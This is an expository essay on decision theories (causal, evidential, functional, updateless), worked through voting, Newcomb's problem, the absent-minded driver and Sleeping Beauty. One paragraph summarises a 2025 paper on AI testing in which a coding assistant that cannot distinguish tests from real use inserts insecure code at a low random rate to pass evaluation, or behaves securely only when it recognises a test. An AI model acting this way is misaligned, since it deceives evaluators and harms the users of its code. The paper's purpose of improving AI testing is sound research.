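Voting resembles the lake case because one vote rarely decides an election. In *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, Greene and Levinstein describe Molly, who thinks Stephen would be a better president than Leopold but finds it inconvenient to vote. If each act is judged only by what it causes, she may do more good by staying at home. They want a moral theory that can take "What if everyone did that?" seriously, so they keep the usual account of good consequences and replace CDT with FDT. Under FDT, Molly asks what would happen if everyone who decides as she does reached the same conclusion.

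Suppose Leopold has 10,000 certain votes and Stephen 9,000, and another 2,000 of Stephen's supporters decide the same way as Molly. Stephen wins by 1,000 if they vote and loses by 1,000 if they don't. A selfish Molly should vote if his victory is worth the trip to her. If only 500 people decide as she does, Stephen loses either way and she may as well stay home.

Unlike rule utilitarianism, this approach takes everyone else's conduct as given. In another of Greene and Levinstein's examples, Umberto is wondering whether to have children. He believes that half the population decides as he does, and that disaster will follow if more than a third of that half have children. A rule allowing all of them to have children would therefore be disastrous, while a rule allowing none of them to would be needlessly strict. The theory suggests that Umberto have children if his desire for them is among the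 strongest third in that half. Strength of desire determines who goes ahead, as the dice did in the lake example, with the advantage that the people who care most get what they want.

Greene and Levinstein let a moral theorist choose how similar two people must be for one to count the other's choice along with her own, to fit the amount of generalising that seems right. They regard this freedom as a virtue. It may be one in a moral theory, but it doesn't suit UDT, because under UDT what matters is what would actually differ if Molly's policy were different. In their example, Molly generalises over Stephen's supporters because those are the people she wants to vote. But if 2,000 of Leopold's supporters weigh inconvenience against civic duty in the same way, her policy brings them out too, whether or not she wants them to vote, and Stephen loses by 11,000 votes to 12,000.

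Greene and Levinstein also explain why they prefer FDT to EDT. Suppose Molly thinks that Stephen is likely to win only if an economic depression is already on its way. Her vote would then be evidence of a depression, so under EDT she could have reason to stay at home, even though her vote would not affect the economy. They add that if she is certain her fellow supporters will vote, EDT gives her no reason to join them, whereas people who ask "What if everyone did that?" still want to do their part. Under UDT, her choice depends on who else is certain. If all 2,000 are equally certain, a policy of staying at home when certain would leave Stephen with no extra votes. If only Molly has seen a reliable forecast, her policy for that situation affects only her own vote, so she can stay at home.

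The same reasoning applies to a boycott. In Greene and Levinstein's example, Jimmy wants to buy a can of cola from a company whose mining makes people ill. The company would stop mining only if a great many customers left, and mining slightly less would help nobody. Jimmy should not buy the cola if enough customers decide as he does, but he can buy it with a clear conscience if very few do.

### The evidentialist's wager

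An altruist who finds CDT more convincing may still have a reason to take correlated choices seriously. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, begins with a version of Newcomb's problem in which lives are at stake. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B, which is closed, holds ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected you to take only B, and none if she expected you to take both. Under CDT, taking both saves one extra life. Under EDT, taking only B saves 8.8 more lives in expectation than taking both (9.9 rather than 1.1).

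Suppose you give EDT a 1% chance of being the right theory and CDT 99%. If you weight the stakes under each theory by your confidence in it, taking both boxes wins by 0.99 to 0.088. EDT's stakes would have to be 11.25 times as large to reverse this. MacAskill and colleagues argue that they probably are, because vast numbers of other people, now or in the future, may face similar choices. If your leaving A behind makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do the same, 1,025 of them are enough. They cite an estimate that Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives. Under EDT, the lives those people save count in favor of leaving A behind, but they don't count under CDT because you don't cause them to be saved.

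The wager depends on the same multiplication that made no difference to the altruist at the lake. When effects add up, multiplying everything by 600 can't change which act EDT or UDT recommends, but it does give that recommendation more weight against a theory whose stakes stay the same. In the threshold version of the lake case, a resident who is 99% confident in CDT would compare a weighted gain of 0.99 from dumping with a weighted loss of 44.

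The argument works only if it is rational to hedge between decision theories. To support hedging, MacAskill and colleagues imagine a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct. Someone about to choose between the boxes ought to buy it, yet both theories recommend saving the $5 and choosing straight away. But a rule for hedging is itself a theory about how to decide, and people can be unsure of that too, which leads to an infinite regress. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has a solution.

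Correlations can also weaken EDT's case for taking one box. Suppose you are choosing between boxes of money for a good charity, and an evil twin faces the same boxes with half the money, which he will give to a cause that undoes your charity's work. His choice always matches yours, which halves EDT's stake from $9,600 to $4,800 and leaves CDT's at $10,000. If people who tend to do the opposite of what you do outnumber those who choose like you, EDT also recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues think such a majority would be surprising unless you had reason to consider yourself unusual.

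In an infinite universe, infinitely many exact copies of you face the boxes, and infinitely many people survive whatever you choose. One way to compare the two outcomes is to look at larger and larger regions around you. As the region grows, the stakes according to EDT grow without limit, so under the hedging rule any credence in EDT above zero is eventually enough to decide the choice. Even someone who thought EDT almost certainly false would have to follow it. This may be a better reason to doubt the hedging rule than to leave a dose of medicine behind.

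MacAskill and colleagues say that the wager also works for FDT, since FDT counts some correlations that aren't causal. But it counts fewer of them than EDT does. A one-point correlation between two people's choices might come from shared culture or genes, and under FDT or UDT such a correlation adds to the stakes only if both choices depend on the same decision procedure, so an altruist can't simply carry over the figure of 1,025.

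### Trading with people nobody can reach

Agents in a large universe may want different things, so they could gain from trade. Treutlein's report concerns agents who care about what happens in places they can never visit or contact. Suppose some of them value art and others value wilderness, wherever in the universe these exist. Each has 100 units of resources, and spending x units on either cause produces √x units of value. An art lover who spends everything on art produces 10 units of art. If she spends half on wilderness, she produces only about 7.1, and no wilderness lover will ever know what she did, so CDT recommends spending everything on art.

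If everyone decides in the same way, and half of them love wilderness, the art lover should consider the average amount of art across all their worlds. If everyone keeps to their own cause, half the worlds produce 10 units of art and the rest produce none, for an average of 5. If they instead split their resources equally between the two causes, every world produces about 7.1 units of art, and both sides gain 41% without communicating.

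The gain shrinks quickly as agents become less confident that the others exist. The table assumes that each side gives the other's cause whatever share makes both best off according to their own values.

| Share of agents that each side thinks has the other's values | Share of resources given to the other's cause | Gain from trading |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

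Treutlein calls this pattern a double decrease, because a less likely partner both receives less and offers less in expectation. The gain falls more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do when value grows with the logarithm of resources.

Even willing traders would have to settle on the same terms without talking. Treutlein suggests that they might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. But that outcome isn't always stable, since some of the agents may do better by forming a smaller group. The terms also depend on what each party would have done without the trade, which is unclear. Campaigners' efforts may also cancel out, if campaigning for their own values is evidence that distant campaigners are doing the same for rival values.

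### Whether two minds run the same algorithm

All these arguments assume there is a fact about which other choices depend on the agent's own. MacAskill denied this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagined an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever the first shows none, and no sign wherever the first shows a minus. The two machines compute the same thing if the foreign minus sign means "positive", and different things if it means what ours does. The answer therefore depends on how people read the symbols, not just on the machines. MacAskill thought the same is true of a person and a predictor. He added that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms at once. If some part of the American economy happened to mirror an agent's decision procedure, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with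 its choice.

Demski replied in the comments that people need such facts for other purposes. For example, anyone who thinks suffering depends on what a brain computes, rather than on what it is made of, already believes there is a fact about which computation is running. He also pointed out that probabilities are subjective too, and that judgements about logical dependence might be no worse. But he accepted that a good account must not imply that every algorithm is running everywhere, and he called the lack of a theory of what depends logically on what a "grave difficulty". He thinks CDT will eventually have to face the same difficulty, because he takes physics to be mathematics, which makes the question of what would physically happen if an agent acted differently ultimately mathematical too.

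The calculator objection mostly doesn't apply to exact copies. Any reading of the symbols that fits one copy fits the other equally well, so the two match under every reading. The objection is much stronger against strangers who merely think alike.

MacAskill also complains that FDT's advice changes abruptly at arbitrary points. If a trait makes people leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem and also, through some mindless mechanism, puts money in the closed box, FDT treats this as a coincidence and recommends taking both boxes. If somebody instead inspects people for the trait and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends leaving the $1,000, because somebody is predicting the choice. A long series of less and less intelligent inspectors connects this case to the first, and somewhere along it a tiny physical change must reverse the advice.

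Demski answered that every theory that maximises expected utility has such jumps, since a small change can always push one option past another. This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the advice changes when m passes 5/7, but the two options are worth the same at that point, so a slight error barely affects the expected payoff. The answer is poor if another mind either runs your algorithm or doesn't, because the value of cooperating would then jump from 0 to 3 at some point that nobody could locate or justify. Demski's reply to another of MacAskill's examples suggests that he favours degrees. If a tenth of Scots take both boxes partly because of a fairy tale they read as children, a Scot who read it might treat that tenth as choosing along with him, and the other Scots' choices as fixed.

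No one has yet turned this idea into a general method. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, though they consider the problem technical rather than philosophical. MacDermott and colleagues say FDT needs something like a formal theory of logical causality.

### How many people decide as you do?

For human beings, UDT's advice is clearest when one of the stakes is much larger than the other. Suppose a resident of the lake can't tell whether 600 people share her way of deciding or only six, and that if it is six, the total will not be close to 500. She should refrain if the chance that it is 600 is above about 0.14%, because the possible harm is so much greater than the savings. UDT's advice is less clear in the prisoner's dilemma. If she knows only that a stranger's choice would match hers with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, UDT recommends defecting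 if the probability is 0.6 and cooperating if it is 0.8.

Both calculations assume that the group has a true size and that she is unsure what it is. If MacAskill is right, there may be no true size, and her 0.14% would not be the probability of anything definite. She could still ask the more practical question of how her neighbours make up their minds. Most of them probably follow habit, or do what they think decent people do, without considering policies. If she decides by working through the arithmetic of thresholds, her choice may depend on the same procedure as the choices of a few other people who do the arithmetic, and hardly at all on what the other residents think.

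## Not knowing whether the choice is being watched

A resident who dumps waste in the lake at night can be sure that nobody is watching, but people often can't be. Suppose Nadia makes hundreds of visits a year to empty the coin boxes of vending machines, and her employer secretly watches one visit in ten, chosen at random, through a camera. If she pockets some coins while nobody is watching, she gains 10. If her employer sees her do it, she pays a fine of 100 but keeps her job. She cares only about her own money.

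If she can't tell which visits the employer is watching, stealing gains her an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9 per visit and costs her 0.1 × 100 = 10, so CDT and UDT both recommend leaving the coins alone.

### A light on the camera

Now suppose each camera has a light that should come on when the employer is watching, and that it is right 90% of the time. In 100 visits, she can expect this pattern:

| | Employer not watching | Employer watching |
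|---|---|---|
| Light off | 81 | 1 |
| Light on | 9 | 9 |

Over the 100 visits, stealing whenever the light is off gains 810 and loses 100, while stealing whenever it is on gains 90 and loses 900. An updateless Nadia chooses the best of four policies, which is to steal only when the light is off. That policy is worth 7.1 per visit, compared with 0 for never stealing, −1 for always stealing, and −8.1 for stealing only when the light is on. A causal Nadia who sees that the light is off is about 99% sure that nobody is watching, so she steals too. Both theories recommend stealing when the light is off if it is right more than about 53% of the time.

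So UDT can recommend a policy of behaving well only when someone seems to be watching. Nadia's policy can depend on the light, so she doesn't have to choose between always being honest and always being dishonest. Repetition makes no difference either. What she gains or loses on one visit doesn't depend on what she does on another, so a thousand visits multiply the gains and the fines equally.

If Nadia minded each unseen theft as much as losing more than 10 of her own money, both theories imply that she should stop stealing. If the employer watched only 5% of visits, both imply that she should steal even without a light, unless the fine grew as watching became rarer.

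The two theories can recommend different actions if something depends on what Nadia would do when the light is off. Suppose the job pays 20 per visit, and at her interview the employer tried to judge whether she would steal when the light is off. If he would hire an honest Nadia with probability 0.9, never stealing is worth 0.9 × 20, or 18 per visit. If he would hire a Nadia who steals when the light is off with probability 0.6, that policy is worth 0.6 × 27.1, or about 16.3. UDT then recommends honesty on every visit, while a causal Nadia who already has the job steals. If the employer is a worse judge and would hire the Nadia who steals with probability 0.7, her policy is worth about 19, and UDT recommends stealing too.

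### The absent-minded driver

A repeated choice is harder to analyse when the result at one point depends on what the agent does at another. The standard model comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man is planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4, and the first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will have to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is because he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

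Any plan he makes in the bar has to treat the two exits alike. Always turning off is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3, and UDT recommends that plan. The problem involves no predictor or copy. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the correlation between the driver's two decisions comes only from his imperfect memory.

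Now suppose he has adopted the plan and sees an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two thirds of his trips, so three fifths of the exits he sees are first exits. If he turns off here, he gets 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 on average. If he continues, he gets 1 if this is the second exit. If it is the first, he reaches the second and follows his plan there, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, the same as turning off. A causal driver who takes his behaviour at the other exit as given has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan always passes this test.

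They called the example a paradox because the driver could instead ask which rule would be best for this exit and any later one. If he keeps his belief that this is the first exit with probability 3/5, the best rule is to continue with a probability of only 1/3. The only plan that this reasoning would not lead him to revise is to continue with a probability of 4/9, and that plan is worth only about 1.19 when evaluated from the bar. The reasoning goes wrong because it treats his chance of having already passed an exit as fixed while changing the rule that determines it. The student who treated "will pass" as a state independent of studying made a similar mistake.

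Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and at the exit, but that this is not an inconsistency. They held that at one exit he can decide only what to do there. Piccione and Rubinstein answered in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that this was an assumption too, and asked what "mysterious psychic process" would convince someone that changing his mind now was no evidence of what he would do later in identical circumstances. That is a fair question for an evidential driver, but a causal driver can ignore such evidence because he won't remember this exit, so his choice here can't influence his choice at the next.

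But a plan can pass the causal test without being the best one. If the first exit is worth 2, the second 0 and driving past both 3, the best plan is always to continue. Yet a driver who expects always to turn off will infer that he is at the first exit and that, if he continued, he would turn off at the second and get nothing, so he turns off. CDT therefore accepts either plan, depending on which one the driver expects to follow, while UDT accepts only always continuing.

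Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, call a plan that passes the test a CDT equilibrium. No small change to such a plan brings an immediate improvement, but a better plan may exist. They look for these equilibria because finding the best plan is computationally intractable in general. In their experiments, a commercial program that guarantees the best plan failed on all but tiny problems.

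*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to tests of AI systems. In its example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. If the assistant gains only from writing insecure code in real use, and can't tell tests from use, its best policy is to write insecure code in about one task in 1,000, chosen at random. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it leaves about ten vulnerabilities in real use. If it can always recognise a test, its best policy is to write secure code in every test and insecure code in every real task.

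### Counting the times one might be watched

The causal driver accepted UDT's plan because he counted exits, which gave him a 3/5 chance of being at the first one. If he counts journeys instead, that chance is 2/3. He turns off at the first exit on a third of journeys and sees both exits on the other two thirds, and he divides the probability of each longer journey equally between its two exits. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and turning off 4/3, so he abandons the plan.

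This choice between ways of counting is familiar from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. "Thirders" think that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of one third, because over many repetitions a third of awakenings would follow heads. "Halfers" think she should assign it one half, because she knew she would wake either way and so has learned nothing.

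A version with Nadia shows why it matters. If a fair coin lands heads, she visits one machine with nobody watching. If it lands tails, she visits two machines, forgetting the first visit before the second, and the employer watches both. Stealing unseen still gains her 10. The table shows how much she values stealing under two different fines.

| How Nadia decides | Fine of 3 each time | Fine of 8 each time |
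|---|---|---|
| UDT, before the toss | 2 | −3 |
| CDT, as a thirder | 1.3 | −2 |
| CDT, as a halfer | 3.5 | 1 |
| EDT, as a halfer | 2 | −3 |
| EDT, as a thirder | −0.7 | −7.3 |

A causal Nadia counts only the fine that this theft would bring. As a thirder she makes up for this by thinking it twice as likely that she is on a watched visit as on an unwatched one. As a halfer she doesn't, so she steals when the fine is 8, which is a losing policy. Piccione and Rubinstein similarly found that someone who reasons like a halfer would repeatedly accept a bet that loses money on average. An evidential Nadia counts both fines, because stealing now is evidence that she steals on the other watched visit too. That works if she is a halfer, but as a thirder she counts the second fine twice.

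In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) observes that a causal thirder and an evidential halfer generally make the same decisions, so nobody can tell from Beauty's choices whether she is a thirder or a halfer. Armstrong proposes to look for the right decision directly, without these probabilities, and describes the result as a version of UDT for such problems. An updateless Nadia uses only the probabilities she had before the coin landed, so she never has to decide how likely it is that this visit is being watched.

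### Could the agent be the prediction?

These beliefs might also help a causal agent that faces a predictor. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulated the agent to decide whether to put $1,000,000 in the closed box. The agent may be unable to tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces this idea to Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006, among others. If the agent is the simulation, leaving the $1,000 behind causes the predictor to fill the box. If the agent is real, leaving the $1,000 only loses that money. An agent that considers the two equally likely gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 on average by taking only the closed box, so CDT recommends doing that. CDT would recommend the same to an agent with any credence above 1 in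 1,001 that it is the simulation.

The same reasoning applies to choices that nobody will ever observe. The passenger at the charity's collection box knows that the driver has left the country. But if the driver predicted his choice by simulating him, the passenger may be the simulation, and the driver would then be watching him. In that case, paying would secure a rescue worth $1,000,000, so a passenger who follows causal decision theory pays if he gives being the simulation a probability of more than about 0.1%.

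With Omega's coin, an agent willing to doubt Omega's word that the coin landed tails should consider itself equally likely to be real or to be a simulation Omega is running after heads. Paying is then worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss.

### Which kinds of dependence allow agreement

Cooper and colleagues look for beliefs about where the agent is that make CDT accept the policy with the best *ex ante* results. They consider any other party whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. Here p is the probability that the agent takes some option, and F(p) is the probability that the other party responds in a given way.

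| How F responds to p | Can suitable beliefs make CDT accept the best policy? |
|---|---|
| As if the other party ran a fixed number of simulations and combined the results | Yes, by counting as a thirder |
| Smoothly | Yes, by a generalised form of thirding |
| Without jumps, but not smoothly | Only in the limit, through ever closer approximations |
| With jumps | Not always |

A predictor who is right 75% of the time fits the first row, because she could toss a coin, simulate the agent on tails, and fill the box at random on heads. In the generalised version, the agent's credence in being the other party depends on how strongly that party responds to small changes in p.

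Jumps in F cause trouble because a causal agent will randomise only between options it values equally. Suppose a predictor fills the closed box only for someone who will take it alone with a probability of exactly one half. The best policy is to toss a fair coin. With some credence in being the prediction, a causal agent would be indifferent between the options when the open box holds $1,000. With the same credence, it wouldn't be indifferent if the box held $2,000, and its beliefs about where it is shouldn't depend on the size of the prize. If F were smooth, the best probability would shift with the prize, and the agent would still value the two options equally.

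Cooper and colleagues also assume that everyone involved randomises afresh at each decision, and show that they can't drop this assumption.

Even where agreement is possible, CDT permits the best policy but does not require it. In one of their examples, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma between twins, a causal thirder can settle on cooperating with about 88% probability, which is the best policy. She can also settle on always defecting, or on cooperating with about 36% probability, which is the worst policy. As with the driver who always turns off, her expectations about herself can keep her in a bad policy that no single change would improve.

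### Agents that care only about themselves

The $499,500 includes money that the simulation would never receive. If the agent is the simulation, the million goes to the real agent, and the simulation probably ends as soon as it has chosen. An agent that cares only about this instance of itself has no reason to earn money for the other one.

Dai made this point about Bomb, in the version where the simulated person also sees a bomb in Left. Someone with such selfish values can reason that if they are the simulation, their choice won't matter to them, and if they are real, taking Left will burn them to death. So they take Right, however likely it is that they are the simulation. UDT can't give this answer, because its utility function can't represent such values, and in effect it makes an agent care about its copies. Someone replied that before opening their eyes, even a person this selfish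 would want to commit to Left. Dai agreed, but said that the person in the story has made no such commitment. Dai didn't know how to argue them out of taking Right without showing that something was wrong with their values.

Armstrong's treatment of Sleeping Beauty also depends on what the copies want. Armstrong notes that Beauty might not give up a chocolate on Monday to have three on Tuesday, when she will have forgotten Monday.

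For an agent that does care about its real counterpart, the simulation argument supports whichever choice in Bomb the agent already expects to make. If it expects always to take Left, real agents like it hardly ever see a bomb, so it is almost certain that it is the simulation. Taking Right would then put a bomb in front of its counterpart, who would take Left and burn, so it takes Left. If it expects always to take Right, it is equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking Left would then mean a 50% chance of burning to death and a 50% chance of saving $100, so it takes Right.

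### Predictions without a simulation

Many predictors don't simulate anybody. A driver who reads faces may notice only a nervous smile. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth, and someone choosing between boxes couldn't be the DNA that the predictor examines. A DNA test doesn't model anyone's thinking, so it isn't covered by the possible reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious. UDT may not recommend leaving the $1,000 in this case either, as with the predictor who went by nationality. Cooper and colleagues count such predictions because they judge which policy is best the way EDT does.

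The argument has more trouble with cases where that dependence exists but the agent can see who it is. Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. If the twins decide in exactly the same way, regardless of shoe colour, UDT recommends cooperating. A twin who follows CDT and sees that her shoes are red knows which twin she is, so she defects. CDT would recommend cooperating only if she gave some probability to being the twin in blue shoes. Cooper and colleagues' method allows this because it doesn't require the agent to rule out being someone who sees something different. But she can see that her shoes are red, so this "probability" seems to express UDT's idea of dependence more than a belief about where she is.

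A flaw in a simulation can work like the light on Nadia's camera. Suppose the real room with the boxes smells of fresh paint, but only one simulation in 10,000 includes the smell. A causal agent that smells paint is almost certain that it isn't in a simulation, so it takes both boxes. UDT also recommends taking both, because this gains $1,000 and has only a one in 10,000 chance of losing $1,000,000, which is an average loss of $100. An updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000 only when it smells nothing, and the predictor nearly always fills the box for an agent that then takes both. If the predictor could work out the whole policy by reasoning, including what the agent does when it smells paint, UDT would recommend leaving the $1,000 in that case too, while the causal agent would still take it.

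## A causal agent that can fix its policy in advance

A causal agent that knows it isn't a simulation takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although a few days earlier it would have paid a great deal to make that impossible. In the problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the closed box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000.

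Suppose the predictor examines the agent on Tuesday, fills the closed box or leaves it empty that evening, and goes away. The agent chooses on Thursday. If the agent assigns probability q to the closed box being full, CDT values taking both boxes at $1,000,000q + $1,000 and taking only the closed box at $1,000,000q, so it recommends taking both whatever q is. EDT values taking only the closed box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, because the choice is evidence of what the predictor expected. UDT assigns the same values because Tuesday's prediction depends on the agent's policy. EDT and UDT therefore both recommend taking only the closed box.

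### The same contract on two days

Now suppose a lawyer offers the agent a contract that would make it physically unable to take the $1,000 on Thursday. The lawyer may come on Monday, before the examination, or on Wednesday, after it.

| Day of the offer | Value of signing, under CDT | Value of declining, under CDT | Causal agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $990,000 | $11,000 | Signs | Leaves the $1,000 with or without the contract |
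| Wednesday | $10,000 | $11,000 | Declines | Leaves the $1,000 with or without the contract |

On Monday, signing changes what the predictor will find when she examines the agent. On Wednesday, the causal agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the box is full, and signing can't change that. It would decline to sign even if it were sure the box was full, because signing would still cost it $1,000.

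Let d be the amount by which signing would raise the chance of a full box. CDT recommends signing when 1,000,000d is greater than 1,000, or when d is above 0.001. On Monday d is 0.98, and on Wednesday it is zero. CDT therefore recommends adopting a policy if doing so will cause enough good, and it ignores any prediction that adopting the policy can't affect.

The date matters only because it determines what the contract can influence. If the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's nationality, d is zero on Monday too, and the causal agent declines. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with the smoking lesion, citing an argument by Simon Burgess. A causal agent would bind itself to leave the $1,000 if the offer came early enough, but would reject a contract never to smoke, however early it came, because signing wouldn't remove the lesion. They take this to suggest that the two problems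 differ in an important way, although CDT treats the final choices alike.

Few people dispute the advice for Monday. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he found that many who would leave the $1,000 would also leave it when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. They argued that committing themselves would make the million likely. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit before the prediction should do so, but by committing he means turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. If the agent still has a decision to make on Thursday, he thinks it should take both boxes.

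A causal agent would pay up to $979,000 for the contract on Monday. If it signed, it would pay up to $1,000 on Wednesday to get out of the contract, because the box would already be filled or empty. If somebody were going to sell releases on Wednesday, the predictor could foresee that, and the contract would be nearly worthless. The agent can foresee all this on Monday, so it would also pay then to make sure that nobody could release it. An updateless agent has no use for either the contract or the release.

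### An agent that can rewrite itself

An agent that could change its own way of deciding wouldn't need a lawyer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* asks what a causal agent would do with this ability, using a prisoner's dilemma between copies:

1. The agent may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each of the two agents may rewrite itself.
4. They play the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, as in the earlier case of the distant copy. At the first step, CDT recommends a rewrite that makes the agent cooperate, because the copy will inherit it and both will get 3. If the agent misses that chance, CDT recommends against the same rewrite at the third step. Each agent still has the same preferences, but it now treats what the other does as independent of its own rewrite, so it expects cooperating only to lower its own payoff.

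CDT generally recommends that an agent rewrite itself to follow whatever policy has the best effects, as judged at the moment of the rewrite. The result is the "Son of CDT" from the case of Omega's coin. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the new agent leaves the $1,000 if the predictor examined it after the rewrite, but takes both boxes if she examined the original causal agent and worked out what its successor would do.

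The outcome therefore depends on when the predictor got her information. Suppose she scans the agent on Sunday, the agent rewrites itself on Monday, and she studies the scan and fills the box on Tuesday. Monday's rewrite comes before the prediction but can't change the scan. The rewritten agent takes both boxes, the predictor works this out from the scan, and the closed box is most likely empty.

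*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows how costly this can be. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy artificial agent. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this and has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides. Under CDT, rewriting itself to refuse would have no influence on his prediction, because he is reasoning from the old code. If he is going to release the virus anyway, refusing loses $50 million more than paying, so the agent leaves itself able to pay. It might even spend $49 million to stop somebody from making it refuse. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. He would not release it against an updateless agent, because that agent would refuse to pay.

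### Unseen choices after a rewrite

A causal agent that has rewritten itself may behave well when nobody is looking. Suppose the hitchhiker can rewrite himself in the desert, before the driver reads his face. He makes himself someone who pays, and later puts $1,000 in the charity's collection box even though the driver has left the country and will never know. If he first gets the chance to rewrite himself when he is already at the box, he keeps the money.

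The resulting policies can be oddly selective. Suppose Bob rewrites himself tonight. He has a causal reason to become someone who keeps any secret Alice tells him from tomorrow on, because she may sense the change and trust him more. He has no such reason to protect what she told him last week, unless she would notice that his new loyalty didn't cover old secrets and trust him less for it. Otherwise, CDT leaves him free to pass those secrets on.

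In the lake case, a selfish causal resident may never reach a point where she gains by rewriting her own policy. Her neighbours think as she does, but they didn't learn it from her, so changing herself won't change them. An updateless resident refrains from dumping because her policy and theirs depend on the same decision procedure. A causal resident would sign a contract that bound everyone, but someone would have to enforce it, and nobody can see who dumps waste at night.

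Binding can also be useful where there is no predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who values getting fit at $1,000,000, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and values skipping a visit at $1,000. Under CDT, he should go today if he expects to make all the other visits and needs this one as well, but he can skip if he expects to skip the rest. Their claim that he will always skip, because going today doesn't make him go next week, is therefore too strong. If he needs 40 visits, a contract forcing him to make them is worth $960,000, and a causal agent would sign it.

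### Judging acts, dispositions and rules separately

Under CDT, it is rational to become someone who leaves the $1,000 but irrational to leave it, so perhaps the two theories answer different questions. MacAskill takes this view in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where he distinguishes a standard of success from a method for achieving it. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill thinks that CDT and EDT offer standards for judging acts, while FDT's defenders mostly argue that it is a good method to follow, so he finds it odd to present them as rivals.

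His alternative is to judge everything by its expected utility, so that the right act, disposition, rule or character is the one with the highest. He calls this view Global CDT when CDT supplies the expected utilities. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Cooperating would then be an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition. He doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because the two words apply to different things.

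MacAskill's reasons for being a cooperator are all causal. The game may be repeated, future opportunities may depend on past cooperation, or other people may be able to tell what someone is like without seeing how they play. None of these applies to the last person in the universe. Under Global CDT, that person should both take the Right box and be disposed to take it.

The contract on Wednesday shows that the two theories disagree about policies as well as acts. By then, the policy of leaving the $1,000 can only cause the loss of $1,000, so Global CDT recommends against both the policy and the act. UDT still recommends both, so it is not simply CDT applied to policies.

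In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that when FDT's defenders compare how agents do over their lifetimes, they are in effect asking which decision rule an engineer should build in. But FDT doesn't quite answer that question either. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT tells him to have children, because if FDT recommended against having them, he might never have been born. An engineer who designs the man's decision rule today can't influence whether his father had children, so the engineer would rather build in a rule that spares him the misery.

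For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about other people. Twins who care about each other's prison sentences as much as their own will both keep silent, and a proud man may prefer ruin to giving in to blackmail. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks it hardly ever arises. His design also covers many unseen choices that UDT doesn't. A caring causal agent moves the loose stone from above the path even if nobody predicted that it would, while a selfish updateless agent leaves it there.

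Christiano thinks that much of the dispute over updatelessness is about words. In a passage that Schmied quotes, he attributes philosophers' lack of interest in updateless theories partly to a different idea of what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean. He treats the dispute between CDT and EDT as separate. He expects a causal theorist who is designing a machine to agree that it shouldn't use CDT, because building it that way would have bad effects. This argument is persuasive if predictors will examine the machine after it is built, but less so if they have already studied the plans, because a causal designer and an updateless one could then want different machines.

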